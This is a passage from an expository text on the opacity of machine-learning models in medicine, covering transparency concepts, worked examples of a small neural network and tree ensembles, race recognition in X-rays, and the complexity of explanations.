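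Seeing the weights also did not help people use the model well. Participants who saw the simple model with visible weights were no more likely to follow its advice when doing so would have helped them. The model priced the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high. Participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct this mistake than those who could not.

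The researchers conclude from the later experiments that the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment itself. When participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model, those who could see its weights corrected its mistakes better than such participants had in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout, the disadvantage of visible weights essentially disappeared. Clinicians assessing patients might cope better than members of the public assessing apartments, but the finding is a reason not to assume that seeing a model's weights will help clinicians catch its errors.

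### A network that recognises digits

The clearest evidence about meaning is still Burrell's own. She trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits. The network had a layer of *hidden units* between the pixels and the answer. Each unit computes an internal feature by multiplying the brightness of every pixel by a weight and adding up the results, then passes on a value that helps to decide between the ten digits. Because each pixel has its own weight, Burrell could draw a unit's weights as a small picture, with lighter and darker areas showing which parts of the image affect the unit most.

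A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 0 would mention a horizontal bar, a diagonal stroke or a closed loop. The digit-recognition network did not divide the task this way. Images of its hidden units showed patches of light and dark that matched no stroke or shape. Scale alone cannot account for the difficulty, because the images fit on a page and a reader can look at every one without knowing what to call it.

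Burrell then trained the network again on the same data and got different weights, because training a neural network starts from random values and can end with many different sets of weights. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution, so repeating the training gives the same weights apart from rounding. Anyone who had worked out what each unit did in Burrell's first network would have had to start again with the second.

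The difference in weights between runs is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the lack of recognisable strokes, because the hidden units of such a network have no fixed order. Swapping two units along with their connections leaves every output unchanged, so two runs could produce much the same patterns in different positions.

People may not recognise digits by bars and loops either. Lipton observes that people's explanations of their decisions are unlikely to reveal how their brains work. A dermatologist who cites an irregular border may have recognised the melanoma before putting the reason into words. The mismatch of meaning is therefore between a model's computation and the reasons people give each other. Medicine depends heavily on those reasons because a colleague can check whether the border is irregular.

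Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, cites research showing that deep networks, unlike people, tend to rely more on texture than on shape in images. A diagnostic model could therefore respond to the lighting in a medical image rather than to the structure of a tumour.

### A spam filter made of readable words

Burrell's other demonstration uses features that are easy to understand. She trained a spam filter that records which of 1,899 words an email contains and ignores their order. Training gives each word a weight, positive if it counts towards spam and negative if it counts against. To judge an email, the filter adds up the weights of the words it finds and compares the total with a threshold.

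Anyone can read the spam filter's weights, which are 0.500810 for "our" and −0.001861 for "Nigeria". The weight for "our" is about 269 times as large in magnitude, and the weight for "Nigeria" is negative, so deleting "Nigeria" from an email would make it look marginally more like spam. But a person would find "Nigeria" the more suspicious word, because it recalls a well-known fraud in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune in return for help moving the money.

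A person recognises the fraudulent email by its story about a stranger, a secret and a large sum of money. The filter may classify the email correctly without representing any story, but a list of its most heavily weighted words would not give the recipient a reason they would have thought of themselves.

The filter was a linear support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary and uses no interactions between features. The mismatch therefore does not require a deep network or any other non-linear model.

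An email that contains 80 words from the vocabulary needs only 80 additions, which a patient reader could do in a few minutes, so one could fairly object that the filter is not opaque at all. Selbst and Barocas would presumably call the treatment of a single email non-intuitive rather than inscrutable. But nobody could keep all 1,899 weights in mind well enough to predict how the filter would treat the next email. Whether the filter counts as opaque also depends largely on the sense of "why" in the definition of opacity. The weights show how the verdict followed from the words, but not why "our" should be a sign of spam. A weight in a linear model can also mislead because it depends on which other features the model contains.

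Some medical models have relied on equally odd evidence. Grote describes a 2021 study of deep networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the networks relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Shoulders are easy to recognize, but no radiologist would use their position to diagnose Covid-19.

The X-ray networks relied on a shortcut that could fail at a hospital with different practices, whereas the word "our" may be a good clue to spam. Both look strange, so people can't tell a flaw from a discovery by strangeness alone. Selbst and Barocas argue that, in machine learning generally, intuition can pick out relationships that are obviously right or wrong, but some of the most valuable patterns are ones nobody would have imagined.

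### Which part of a diagnostic model is opaque?

Scale and meaning both make a model hard to understand. Philosophers have also tried to identify what people fail to understand about it. Kathleen Creel proposed the most widely used answer in 2020, distinguishing three kinds of transparency that apply to any complex computer program.

*Functional transparency*, which Duede labels "algorithmic," is knowledge of the overall rule that a program follows. The pneumonia regression has this kind of transparency because its rule is to add up weighted findings and convert the total into a risk. Engineers can state the general design of the mole classifier, but they cannot state the rule by which it separates melanomas from harmless moles. That rule developed during training, without anyone writing it.

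*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. In the regression, each finding has one weight, so the part of the formula that deals with confusion is easy to find. A deep network's code can be short and readable, but most of what distinguishes one trained network from another is in the parameters. Duede argues that deep networks also lack structural transparency, because nobody can tell how the weights carry out the learned rule. This can be true even when every weight is open to inspection.

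*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the machine involved. Even a simple model can lack it. Suppose an American laboratory sends the pneumonia software a blood urea nitrogen of 17 mg/dL, equivalent to a urea of about 6 mmol/L. If the software fails to convert the units, it treats the 17 as mmol/L, which is above 7, and adds 0.8 to the patient's total. The 71-year-old's risk comes out at 16.8% instead of 8.3%. A doctor who understood the formula would still not know why the risk was so high until somebody checked the input data.

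A deep network can be partly transparent in this respect. A log can show that the mole classifier received the right photograph and that the hospital was running the current version, although nobody could follow the multiplications that led from the photograph to the output. Grote treats the distinction between functional and run opacity as the same as the one between explaining a whole model and explaining a single output. This is convenient for discussing explanation tools, but it draws attention away from faults such as the wrong units.

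The distinction between training opacity and inference opacity comes from Anders Søgaard. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* quotes Søgaard's 2023 definitions. Both definitions depend on what experts can tell "upon inspection", so learning something useful by covering part of a mole in an image would not make the classifier any less opaque in Søgaard's sense.

The table applies both sets of terms to the two medical models.

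| Kind of knowledge | Pneumonia regression | Mole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: what rule does it follow? | Add the weighted findings and a constant, then convert to a risk | Nobody can state the rule that separates melanomas from other moles |
| Structural: how do the code and parameters carry out the rule? | One weight for each finding | Nobody can match the 25 million parameters to parts of a rule |
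| Run: what happened this time? | A log shows the findings and the sum | A log shows the photograph and version, but the calculation is too long to follow |
| Inference: why this output for this input? | Age, fast breathing and the constant give 8.3% | Experts cannot say on inspection why the output is 91% |
| Training: how did the data lead to the parameters? | The weights are those that best fit past outcomes | Experts cannot trace the parameters back to particular photographs |

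Burrell's spam filter shows that a model's training can be easier to understand than its inference. The filter is a linear support vector machine, which has a single best set of word weights, so its training is well understood, and repeating it on the same emails would give almost the same result. However, the way it classifies an email still does not match the reasons a person would give.

The rows of the table matter to different people. A doctor with a patient waiting wants to know why the model gave this output and whether it had the right data. Grote argues that an auditor needs functional transparency to judge whether a model will work at another hospital, because a network that relies on shoulder position may do well in every test at the hospital where it was trained. Training opacity matters most to whoever maintains the model. If a hospital retrains its mole classifier on another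 year of photographs, the engineers cannot assume that what they learned about the old version applies to the new one.

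## Why do deep neural networks resist explanation?

Each step inside a deep network is as simple as the arithmetic of the pneumonia regression. Deep networks are hard to explain because of how these steps combine, and the difficulty begins to appear in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network with two hidden units

The invented network below uses three findings from the pneumonia example: confusion, fast breathing and age 65 or over. It has two hidden units between the findings and the answer. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the findings, adds a constant and passes the total through an *activation function*. A common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), turns a negative total into zero and leaves a positive total unchanged. The 71-year-old is breathing fast but is not confused, so the findings are 0, 1 and 1.

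| | Weight for confusion | Weight for fast breathing | Weight for age | Constant | Total for this patient | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unit 2 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last step treats the two units as if they were findings. It multiplies unit 1 by 1.0 and unit 2 by 0.5, then adds a constant of −3.2:

z = −3.2 + (1.0 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = −2.4

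That is a risk of 8.3%, the same as in the regression. Both models also predict that the risk would be 4.3% if the patient's breathing slowed. Their predictions differ for other patients. In the regression, fast breathing adds 0.7 to *z* for everyone, but in the network the amount varies from patient to patient.

| Patient | Risk without fast breathing | Risk with fast breathing | Added to z |
|---|---|---|---|
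| Under 65, not confused | 3.9% | 4.3% | 0.1 |
| 65 or over, not confused | 4.3% | 8.3% | 0.7 |
| Under 65, confused | 6.9% | 10.9% | 0.5 |
| 65 or over, confused | 10.9% | 16.8% | 0.5 |

A reader cannot learn what fast breathing does from any single one of the network's 11 parameters. Fast breathing has a weight of 0.5 in unit 1 and 1.0 in unit 2, but when confusion is present, it pushes unit 2's total below zero, and fast breathing then counts only through unit 1.

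The activation function causes this. Without it, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, with weights of 0.5 for confusion, 1.0 for fast breathing and 0.75 for age, and a constant of −4.15. A doctor could read those four numbers as before. A network of any depth that only multiplies by fixed weights and adds is equivalent to a linear model.

A deep network repeats the hidden layer many times. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, write the general rule in one line:

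h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of values that layer *i* produces, W⁽ⁱ⁾ is its table of weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is its list of constants and *f* is the activation function. The list h⁽⁰⁾ holds the input features, which are the three findings in the small network and the pixels in an X-ray classifier. Many image networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, an operation called convolution. Convolution lets the mole classifier perform four billion multiplications with only 25 million parameters.

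### How training sets the weights

Training uses *gradient descent*. For each parameter, the computer works out how steeply the penalty would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose the 71-year-old dies. The network gave death a probability of 0.083, so its error is 0.083 − 1, or −0.917. The slope for the weight on unit 1 is the error times the unit's value, −0.917 × 0.6 = −0.55. With a learning rate of 0.1, that weight rises from 1.0 to 1.055.

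For a weight inside a hidden unit, the computer also multiplies by the weight that connects the unit to the output. The fast-breathing weight in unit 1 therefore rises by 0.092 and the one in unit 2 by only 0.046, because unit 2 counts half as much in the final sum. Passing the error back through the layers in this way is called *backpropagation*. The two confusion weights don't change, because the patient was not confused. The other nine parameters all change, and the network's estimate for the same patient rises from 8.3% to 13.0%.

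The step also changes the estimates for other patients. A confused patient under 65 has neither of the findings that the dead patient had, yet that patient's estimated risk rises from 6.9% to 8.5%, because both estimates depend on unit 1 and the constants. Real training repeats such steps many thousands of times, usually on small batches of patients. Nobody decides what a hidden unit should respond to; that results from whichever adjustments lower the penalty.

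### Why reading the parameters does not help

DenseNet-121, a network that researchers often use for chest X-rays, has about 8 million parameters. ResNet-34, another common choice, has about 21 million. Medical language models are far larger. Google's MedGemma, which handles text and images, comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and the company's earlier Med-PaLM had 540 billion. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish their parameter counts.

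Size would matter less if each parameter had its own meaning, as each weight in a regression does. But as Duede argues, inspecting a network's weights does not reveal the rule the network computes. In the small network, the main obstacle was that the effect of one finding depended on the others. A table can list all eight kinds of patient that three findings produce, but 20 findings produce more than a million, which is too many to list.

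Barceló and colleagues proved that explaining a neural network's answer can be hard even for a computer. They asked, among other things, how few input features would have to change to reverse a model's yes-or-no answer. For a linear model, a computer can rank the features by how far each would move the total and change the most influential first. This shortcut fails for a network, because changing one feature alters the effect of changing the next. The problem is NP-complete for networks, so no method can solve every case efficiently unless P equals NP, which they assume is false. Efficient methods exist for linear models and single decision trees.

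The proof concerns the hardest cases, and a particular medical network might be easier. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that computing time is the right measure of what people can understand. But assuming P ≠ NP, their result rules out a general and efficient way to answer one of the most natural questions a patient could ask: what would have had to be different for the network to give another result?

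Explaining a network by naming what each hidden unit responds to is also difficult. Burrell could not name the units in her digit network. In larger networks, some units respond to several unrelated things. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI described a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more patterns than it has units by giving each pattern its own combination of them. Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated it in 2022 in very small networks trained on artificial data. An invented example shows how three patterns can fit into two units, whose values may be negative here:

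| Pattern in the X-ray | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 1 | 0 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rib fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a pattern, the next layer multiplies the two units' values by that pattern's row and adds the results. If the image contains only a pacemaker, the check for a pacemaker gives 1, while the checks for fluid and for a fracture both give −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The next layer therefore detects only the pacemaker, but someone who looked at unit A alone would see −0.5 and could not tell a pacemaker from a fracture.

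The arrangement works as long as the patterns seldom occur together. If the patient has both fluid and a pacemaker, the check for each gives only about 0.5. This does little harm in training when most patterns are rare, as most abnormalities on X-rays are.

In superposition, one unit helps represent several patterns and one pattern is spread over several units, so naming the units one at a time would fail even if the reader had unlimited time. The next layer can still recover the patterns, and researchers now try to do the same with tools such as sparse autoencoders. The clearest demonstrations of superposition come from artificial tasks and general-purpose networks, so developers would have to measure how much a given diagnostic network relies on it.

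### Race in chest X-rays

Evidence from medical imaging suggests that a network's internal features often don't correspond to the signs a doctor looks for. This is a separate problem from the features being hard to read.

Radiologists who try to tell a patient's race from a scan do no better than chance, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it using patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. Given a chest X-ray from a Black patient and one from an Asian or White patient, the networks gave the Black patient's image the higher score for Black race 94% to 99% of the time. On images from hospitals not used in training, the figure was 96% to 98%. Networks also recognised race in CT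 scans, in X-rays of the hand and neck and, less reliably, in mammograms.

The team then looked for the clue the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave 55%, barely better than guessing, the patients' diagnoses gave 61% at best, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave only 65%. Black patients have denser bones on average, so the team clipped the brightest parts of the images to remove information about bone, and the networks still scored 94% to 96%. A network trained on data with the same mix of diseases in each group scored lower, at 75%, which could mean that disease carries more of the signal than the other tests suggested, or only that the network had fewer images to learn from.

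The tests on degraded images gave the strangest results:

- A filter that removed everything except fine texture left no recognisable anatomy. Radiologists on the team could not tell that the pictures were X-rays, but the networks still performed well.
- The opposite filter, which keeps broad shapes and removes fine detail, made little difference until the blurring was severe.
- At 160 by 160 pixels, the networks scored above 95%. At 4 by 4 pixels, they still did better than chance.
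- In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole.

Gichoya and colleagues also covered the image areas that saliency maps had marked as influential. Scores fell but stayed at 67% or above. The team could not isolate any feature that explained the result.

Later researchers have explained part of it. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the clue lay in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. It partly does. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), summarising the research in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that a count of how many pixels have each shade, without their locations, is enough to identify race. That would help explain why cutting up the image made so little difference.

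The shades depend partly on how staff take the X-ray. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) traces some of the effect to technical settings, and Sutariya and Petersen single out the direction from which the X-ray is taken. Staff often X-ray very sick patients in bed with a portable machine, from the front instead of from behind. If one group of patients has more of these X-rays than another, the appearance of the image becomes a clue to race. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, reached a similar conclusion with an AI system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. It named the right difference first in only about 47% of its benchmark tests, so its account of race still needs confirmation.

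Studies of the heart support the same conclusion. In ultrasound videos, networks predicted race less accurately and did not generalize well to other hospitals. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* attributes their limited success to known differences between the patient groups. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* finds most of the clues to race outside the heart, in the fat under the skin and in image artefacts.

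Technical settings are unlikely to fully explain how networks recognise race from chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital site could still do it. In August 2026, *AI alignment in medical imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2026) still described the exact mechanism as unclear. Many groups have worked on this one ability for four years, with full access to the networks and the images, and have only partly explained it.

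### Do diagnostic networks use what they can detect?

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to identify patients' race, so their result shows that the images contain this information, not that a network trained to detect pneumonia would use it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that networks trained only to detect disease also pick up information about race, both from X-rays and from other kinds of image. Gichoya and colleagues went further and suggested that AI models appear to use race in ways that lead to different outcomes for different groups.

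Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested that step. They trained a simple linear model on the internal features of six networks to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. Another linear model could tell Black from White patients 83% of the time from the same features. When the team removed the part of the features that a linear model could use to predict race, detection of the findings got worse by only 0.15 percentage points on average. Removing the part that could be used to predict heart failure, which was harder to predict from the features, lowered detection by 1.8 points.

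So the networks held a great deal of information about race, but their diagnoses barely depended on it. Accuracy still differed by an average of 6.9 points between the best-served and worst-served racial groups, and removing the race signal did not narrow the gap. Kim and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from differences between groups in how common and how visible the findings are.

The subtraction did not remove all the information about race. A small neural network could still recover race from what was left 91% of the time. The information was spread through the internal features in a form that no weighted sum could pick out, but a more flexible diagnostic network could in principle have used it. An auditor who searched for race with a linear model and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the network contained no information about it.

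### Fine detail in mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compares neural networks with radiologists at diagnosing breast cancer. Ten radiologists read the same 720 screening exams and judged whether each breast had cancer. For each reading, the researchers filtered fine detail out of the images at one of nine strengths chosen at random, one of which was no filtering. Five networks, trained on unfiltered mammograms, judged every exam at every strength. If removing some detail changes a reader's answers, the reader was relying on that detail.

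The results depended on the type of lesion. Filtering out microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, made both radiologists and networks less confident and less accurate. For soft tissue lesions, which are larger areas of dense or distorted tissue, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists. But it made the networks less confident and worse at telling cancers from other cases, because they had been relying on fine detail that the radiologists didn't need.

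Radiologists can see blurring of this kind from about 0.4 mm, and the difference remained at greater strengths, so the detail was visible to them. They also relied on different areas of the image than the networks did. Seven radiologists marked up to three suspicious areas on each image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the marked areas harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image.

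A second experiment by Makino and colleagues limits what can be concluded from this. Networks trained on filtered images from the start separated soft tissue cancers from other cases about as well as the original networks had, so the networks did not need the fine detail either. The original networks had used it because it was present in their training images, and much of their later drop in performance came from being tested on images unlike those. The sample was also small, with about 30 malignant soft tissue lesions.

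The second experiment makes networks look even harder to explain, because two of them can be about equally good at finding the same cancers while relying on different parts of the image. Their accuracy does not reveal which part either one uses. Makino and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier, approved in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false alarms rose by 40% when researchers tested it on outside images. Broadbent and Grote (2022), in *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?*, point out that hypotheses about why a network works usually come after the fact, which makes them a weak basis for trusting the network in a new setting.

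### Is training beyond explanation?

Knowing that a network relies on fine detail doesn't explain how it came to do so. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is opaque because a network in training is a complex system, like the weather or an ecosystem. Their term "learning opacity" is slightly broader than training opacity because it also covers puzzles such as why some training runs stall. They base their argument on three properties.

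The outcome of training depends partly on the network's initial weights, which the computer draws at random from a range that developers choose. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which changing only that range altered the error rate on new images by up to 12%, and another in which a network learned with one range but not with a different one. The small pneumonia network can fail in a similar way. If unit 2's constant had started at −3 instead of −1.1, its total would be negative for every possible patient, so ReLU would always turn it into zero. Every slope that passes through the unit would then be zero too, so training would never change the unit's weights, and the network would permanently have only one working unit.

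Training also involves feedback, because each weight's next step depends on the slope of the penalty, and the slope depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. In the worked example, unit 1's weights moved twice as far as unit 2's because of the output weights, but the same step changed the output weights, so the ratio will be different in the next step. Stein and Raidl think this may be why researchers have no manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Researchers have to generalise from experiments, and some published results have failed to replicate.

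The third property is sensitivity to the training data, including the order of the examples. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, an invisible change to a single training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers had designed the change to do damage, so ordinary variation in a hospital's data would rarely have such an effect. But the experiment shows that inspecting the training images cannot rule out such an effect.

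Stein and Raidl then argue that these properties are essential to how networks learn, so removing them would mean giving up that way of learning. They conclude that some "sources of opacity in ML may hence be irreducible", and add that reducing opacity by any means other than building interpretable models from the outset might be unrealistic.

Logistic regression is a problem for this argument. When it is trained by gradient descent, each weight's step depends on the predicted risk, and therefore on every other weight, which is feedback. Its weights also change with the data. Yet its training is easy to understand, because it normally has one best solution, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Feedback and sensitivity to data therefore cannot make training opaque by themselves. If they contribute to opacity at all, they do so only in combination with hidden layers and activation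 functions, which allow many different solutions.

The comparison with the weather also fails on a point that Stein and Raidl concede. Meteorologists can never measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors grow, whereas developers have the exact starting weights, data and update rule. They can also record every step or run the training again with one thing changed. But they lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to foresee the general outcome without doing the full calculation. Stein and Raidl's claim that learning opacity is not a matter of "cognitive limitation" is therefore odd, because what somebody can foresee without calculating depends on the person as well as the system. This is close to Burrell's idea of a mismatch.

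An outcome nobody could have predicted may still be explainable afterwards. Stein and Raidl use the example of a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny displacement decides which way it rolls. Once it has rolled left, anyone who recorded its starting position can say why. A similar account of a network with millions of weights would be far too long to follow, but a useful explanation may not need every weight. Ecologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without following each hunt, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similar level of description for networks. They note that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested whether explanations of training still hold when the data change.

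Their argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that developers will probably remain unable to predict in detail what a network will learn. It has less bearing on inference opacity, because the weights are fixed once training stops, and researchers can study the finished network without knowing how it got there, as Makino and colleagues did with mammograms. If the mole classifier relies on ink marks, a test can reveal this even if nobody ever finds out which training photographs were responsible.

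## Why are many decision trees together opaque when one is not?

Deep networks are hard to read partly because their internal features have no names, but every step in a decision tree is a question about a named input feature, such as the patient's age, and a doctor can answer it. Yet a model made of several hundred trees is also opaque, and the difficulty begins with as few as three.

### From one tree to three

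Training builds a decision tree from the top down. The computer tries many questions, keeps the one that best separates the patients who died from those who survived, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It stops when the groups become small or the tree reaches a depth set by the developers. Each end point, called a *leaf*, holds an output.

In an invented decision tree for pneumonia, the first question is whether the patient is 65 or over. For patients who are, the second question is whether they take 30 or more breaths a minute. For younger patients, it is whether they are confused. A yes to the second question means high risk and a no means low risk. For the 71-year-old from the earlier examples, who takes 32 breaths a minute, both answers are yes. That path is a single if-then rule: if a patient is 65 or over and takes 30 or more breaths a minute, the risk is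 high. The tree contains only four such rules.

Suppose the hospital adds two trees and takes the majority vote. The 71-year-old has a urea of 6 mmol/L and normal blood pressure, and is not confused. In each tree, a yes to the follow-up question is a vote for high risk.

| Tree | First question | Follow-up if yes | Follow-up if no | Vote for the 71-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 or over? | 30 or more breaths a minute? | Confused? | High |
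| 2 | Confused? | 25 or more breaths a minute? | Low blood pressure? | Low |
| 3 | 70 or over? | Urea above 5 mmol/L? | Low blood pressure? | High |

The result is high risk by two votes to one, but none of the three paths explains it. Tree 1's rule also covers a 68-year-old with the same breathing rate, urea and blood pressure, but the ensemble rates that patient as low risk because tree 3 now votes low risk. Tree 3's rule, that patients of 70 or over with a urea above 5 are at high risk, fails for a 71-year-old who breathes slowly. The ensemble does rate every patient of 70 or over who takes 30 or more breaths a minute and has a urea above 5 as high risk, whatever the other findings, but none of the trees contains that rule.

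That rule covers only some of the patients whom the ensemble rates as high risk. A confused 50-year-old who takes 26 breaths a minute is also rated high risk, through trees 1 and 2. To describe the ensemble completely, a reader would have to consider which leaves can occur together. Three trees with four leaves each have 12 leaf rules but 64 combinations of leaves. Only 30 of those are possible, since nobody is both under 65 and at least 70.

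### Five hundred trees

Practical ensembles are much larger. A tree with six levels of questions has up to 64 leaves, so 500 such trees hold up to 32,000 leaf rules. Each prediction requires answering six questions about the patient in each tree, or 3,000 in total. At one question a second, a reader could trace a single prediction in 50 minutes. The reader would then have 500 votes and 500 paths of six conditions each, and would still have to work out which conditions mattered to the result.

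The number of possibleQcombinations of leaves now has 904 digits. Nearly all of these combinations are self-contradictory, but with 20 input features up to about 10^64 could be possible. The same feature also appears with many different cut-offs. One tree may split patients at age 65, another at 67 and another at 70, so the ensemble has no single threshold for old age that a doctor could remember or dispute.

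The mismatch here is mostly one of scale, because every question concerns a familiar measurement.

### Random forests and boosting

Developers accept this loss of clarity because single trees are unstable. A small change in the training data can alter the first question and, as a result, the rest of the tree. A *random forest* reduces the problem by training many trees separately. Each tree learns from a random sample of the patients, and each of its questions must come from a random selection of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and many of these cancel out when the forest combines their outputs.

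Each tree in a forest is a rough model of the whole task. A doctor who reads one tree learns something about how the others are likely to work, even though most of them may make a different prediction.

*Boosting* trains the trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. Each tree usually contributes an amount to a running total instead of a vote. Suppose a boosted pneumonia model starts every patient at a total, *z*, of −3.0, which corresponds to a risk of 4.7%. Its first tree adds 0.9 for patients who take 30 or more breaths a minute and subtracts 0.1 for everyone else. The 71-year-old's total rises to −2.1, a risk of 10.9%.

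Suppose this is too high for fast-breathing patients with normal urea. The next tree learns to subtract 0.3 for fast-breathing patients whose urea is 7 or below and add 0.4 for those whose urea is higher. It makes no change for patients who breathe slowly. The 71-year-old ends up at −2.4, or 8.3%.

Someone who read only the second of these trees would conclude that fast breathing protects patients with normal urea. But in the whole model, fast breathing raises this patient's risk from 4.3% to 8.3%. The subtraction of 0.3 corrects an overestimate by the tree before it and has no medical meaning of its own. In a model with 500 boosted trees, the last one corrects the combined error of the other 499. Reading boosted trees one at a time can therefore mislead in a way that reading a forest's trees usually does not.

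### Tree ensembles in hospitals

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is a widely used tree ensemble that did better than the regression it replaced. In 2020 Stephanie Hyland and colleagues in Switzerland described an early-warning system for intensive care that predicts circulatory failure, in which the organs no longer receive enough blood. They trained boosted trees on 240 patient-years of records from a hospital in Bern. On test patients the system predicted 90% of the failures, with 82% identified more than two hours in advance, and it raised an average of one alarm per patient every 20 hours. The test used past records, so it couldn't measure whether the alarms would have saved anyone.

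The system produces a new score every five minutes. If it had 500 trees of depth six, ten newer scores would have appeared by the time a clinician finished tracing one by hand, so nobody could check the model by reading it at the bedside.

### Three exact kinds of explanation

A computer can analyze the trees for the clinician if someone defines what counts as an explanation. Researchers have precisely defined several kinds of explanation.

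A *sufficient reason* is a set of the patient's findings that guarantees the output, whatever values the other findings take. In the three-tree ensemble, the smallest sufficient reason for the 71-year-old's result consists of age, breathing rate and urea. The path to the leaf in a single tree is always a sufficient reason, but it may include findings that aren't needed. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tree that recognises Cattleya orchids. One plant's path tests four traits, but two of them, fragrant flowers and a particular growth habit, are enough to guarantee the output.

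A *minimum contrastive reason* is the smallest set of findings that, if changed, could reverse the output. For the 71-year-old, one change is enough. The result would be low risk if the patient took 20 breaths a minute, had a urea of 4 or were 60 years old.

A *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory, is a finding's share of the difference between the patient's output and a reference output. Suppose the reference is a 50-year-old who takes 18 breaths a minute, has a urea of 4 and normal blood pressure, and is not confused. All three trees rate this person as low risk. The computer switches age, breathing rate and urea to the 71-year-old's values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. It does this in all six orders and averages the results. The verdict changes to high risk only at the last switch. Each finding comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a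 Shapley value of one third.

### What becomes hard to compute

Barceló and colleagues began the practice of ranking types of model by how hard their explanations are to compute. They proved that finding the fewest changes to its input that would reverse a neural network's answer is NP-complete. They call one type of model more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is an easier class of problem. The ranking depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is tractable for a linear model, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, but it is NP-complete for a family of diagrams that includes decision trees. Counting how many patients with certain findings would get a given output is tractable for those diagrams but hard for linear models.

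In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ensembles, building on earlier results for random forests. They asked five questions about a single yes-or-no output.

| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Do these findings guarantee the output? | Tractable | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest change that could reverse it? | Tractable | Hard (NP-complete) |
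| What is the smallest set of findings that guarantees it? | Hard (NP-complete) | Harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How often would it stay the same if the other findings varied at random? | Tractable | Hard (#P-complete) |
| What is each finding's Shapley value? | Tractable | Hard (#P-hard) |

The labels in brackets name classes of problem. If a problem is labelled hard, no method can solve every case of it in polynomial time unless P equals NP. Neural networks show no such jump when combined, because a single network is already hard to explain and a computer can quickly merge several networks and their vote into one larger network.

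Bassan and colleagues prove that all five questions stay hard for ensembles even when every tree has a small fixed size. The difficulty comes from the vote, as one of their constructions shows. Take a list of danger signs, such as "confused with raised urea, or over 65 with low blood pressure, or under 65 with fast breathing". Each item gets its own small tree, which votes yes only for patients who fit that item. Two dummy trees that always vote yes are added to these three, so one more yes makes a majority of three out of five. The ensemble's output is therefore yes whenever a patient fits any item on the list, and it can be no only if some possible patient fits none of them. Determining whether such a patient exists is a standard hard problem for long lists, even if no item has more than three conditions.

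Reducing the number of trees helps because a computer can then go through all the combinations of leaves, as with the 64 combinations above. For *k* trees with *m* leaves each, this takes on the order of *m* to the power *k* steps, which is polynomial in *m* as long as *k* is fixed. This makes four of the five questions tractable. The fifth, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is hard even for one tree.

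However, "few" has to mean very few. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 262,144 combinations of leaves. Ten such trees have more than 10^18, which would take over 36 years to check at a billion a second. Some methods may avoid checking every combination, but there is no sign that they would make an ensemble of 500 trees easy to check.

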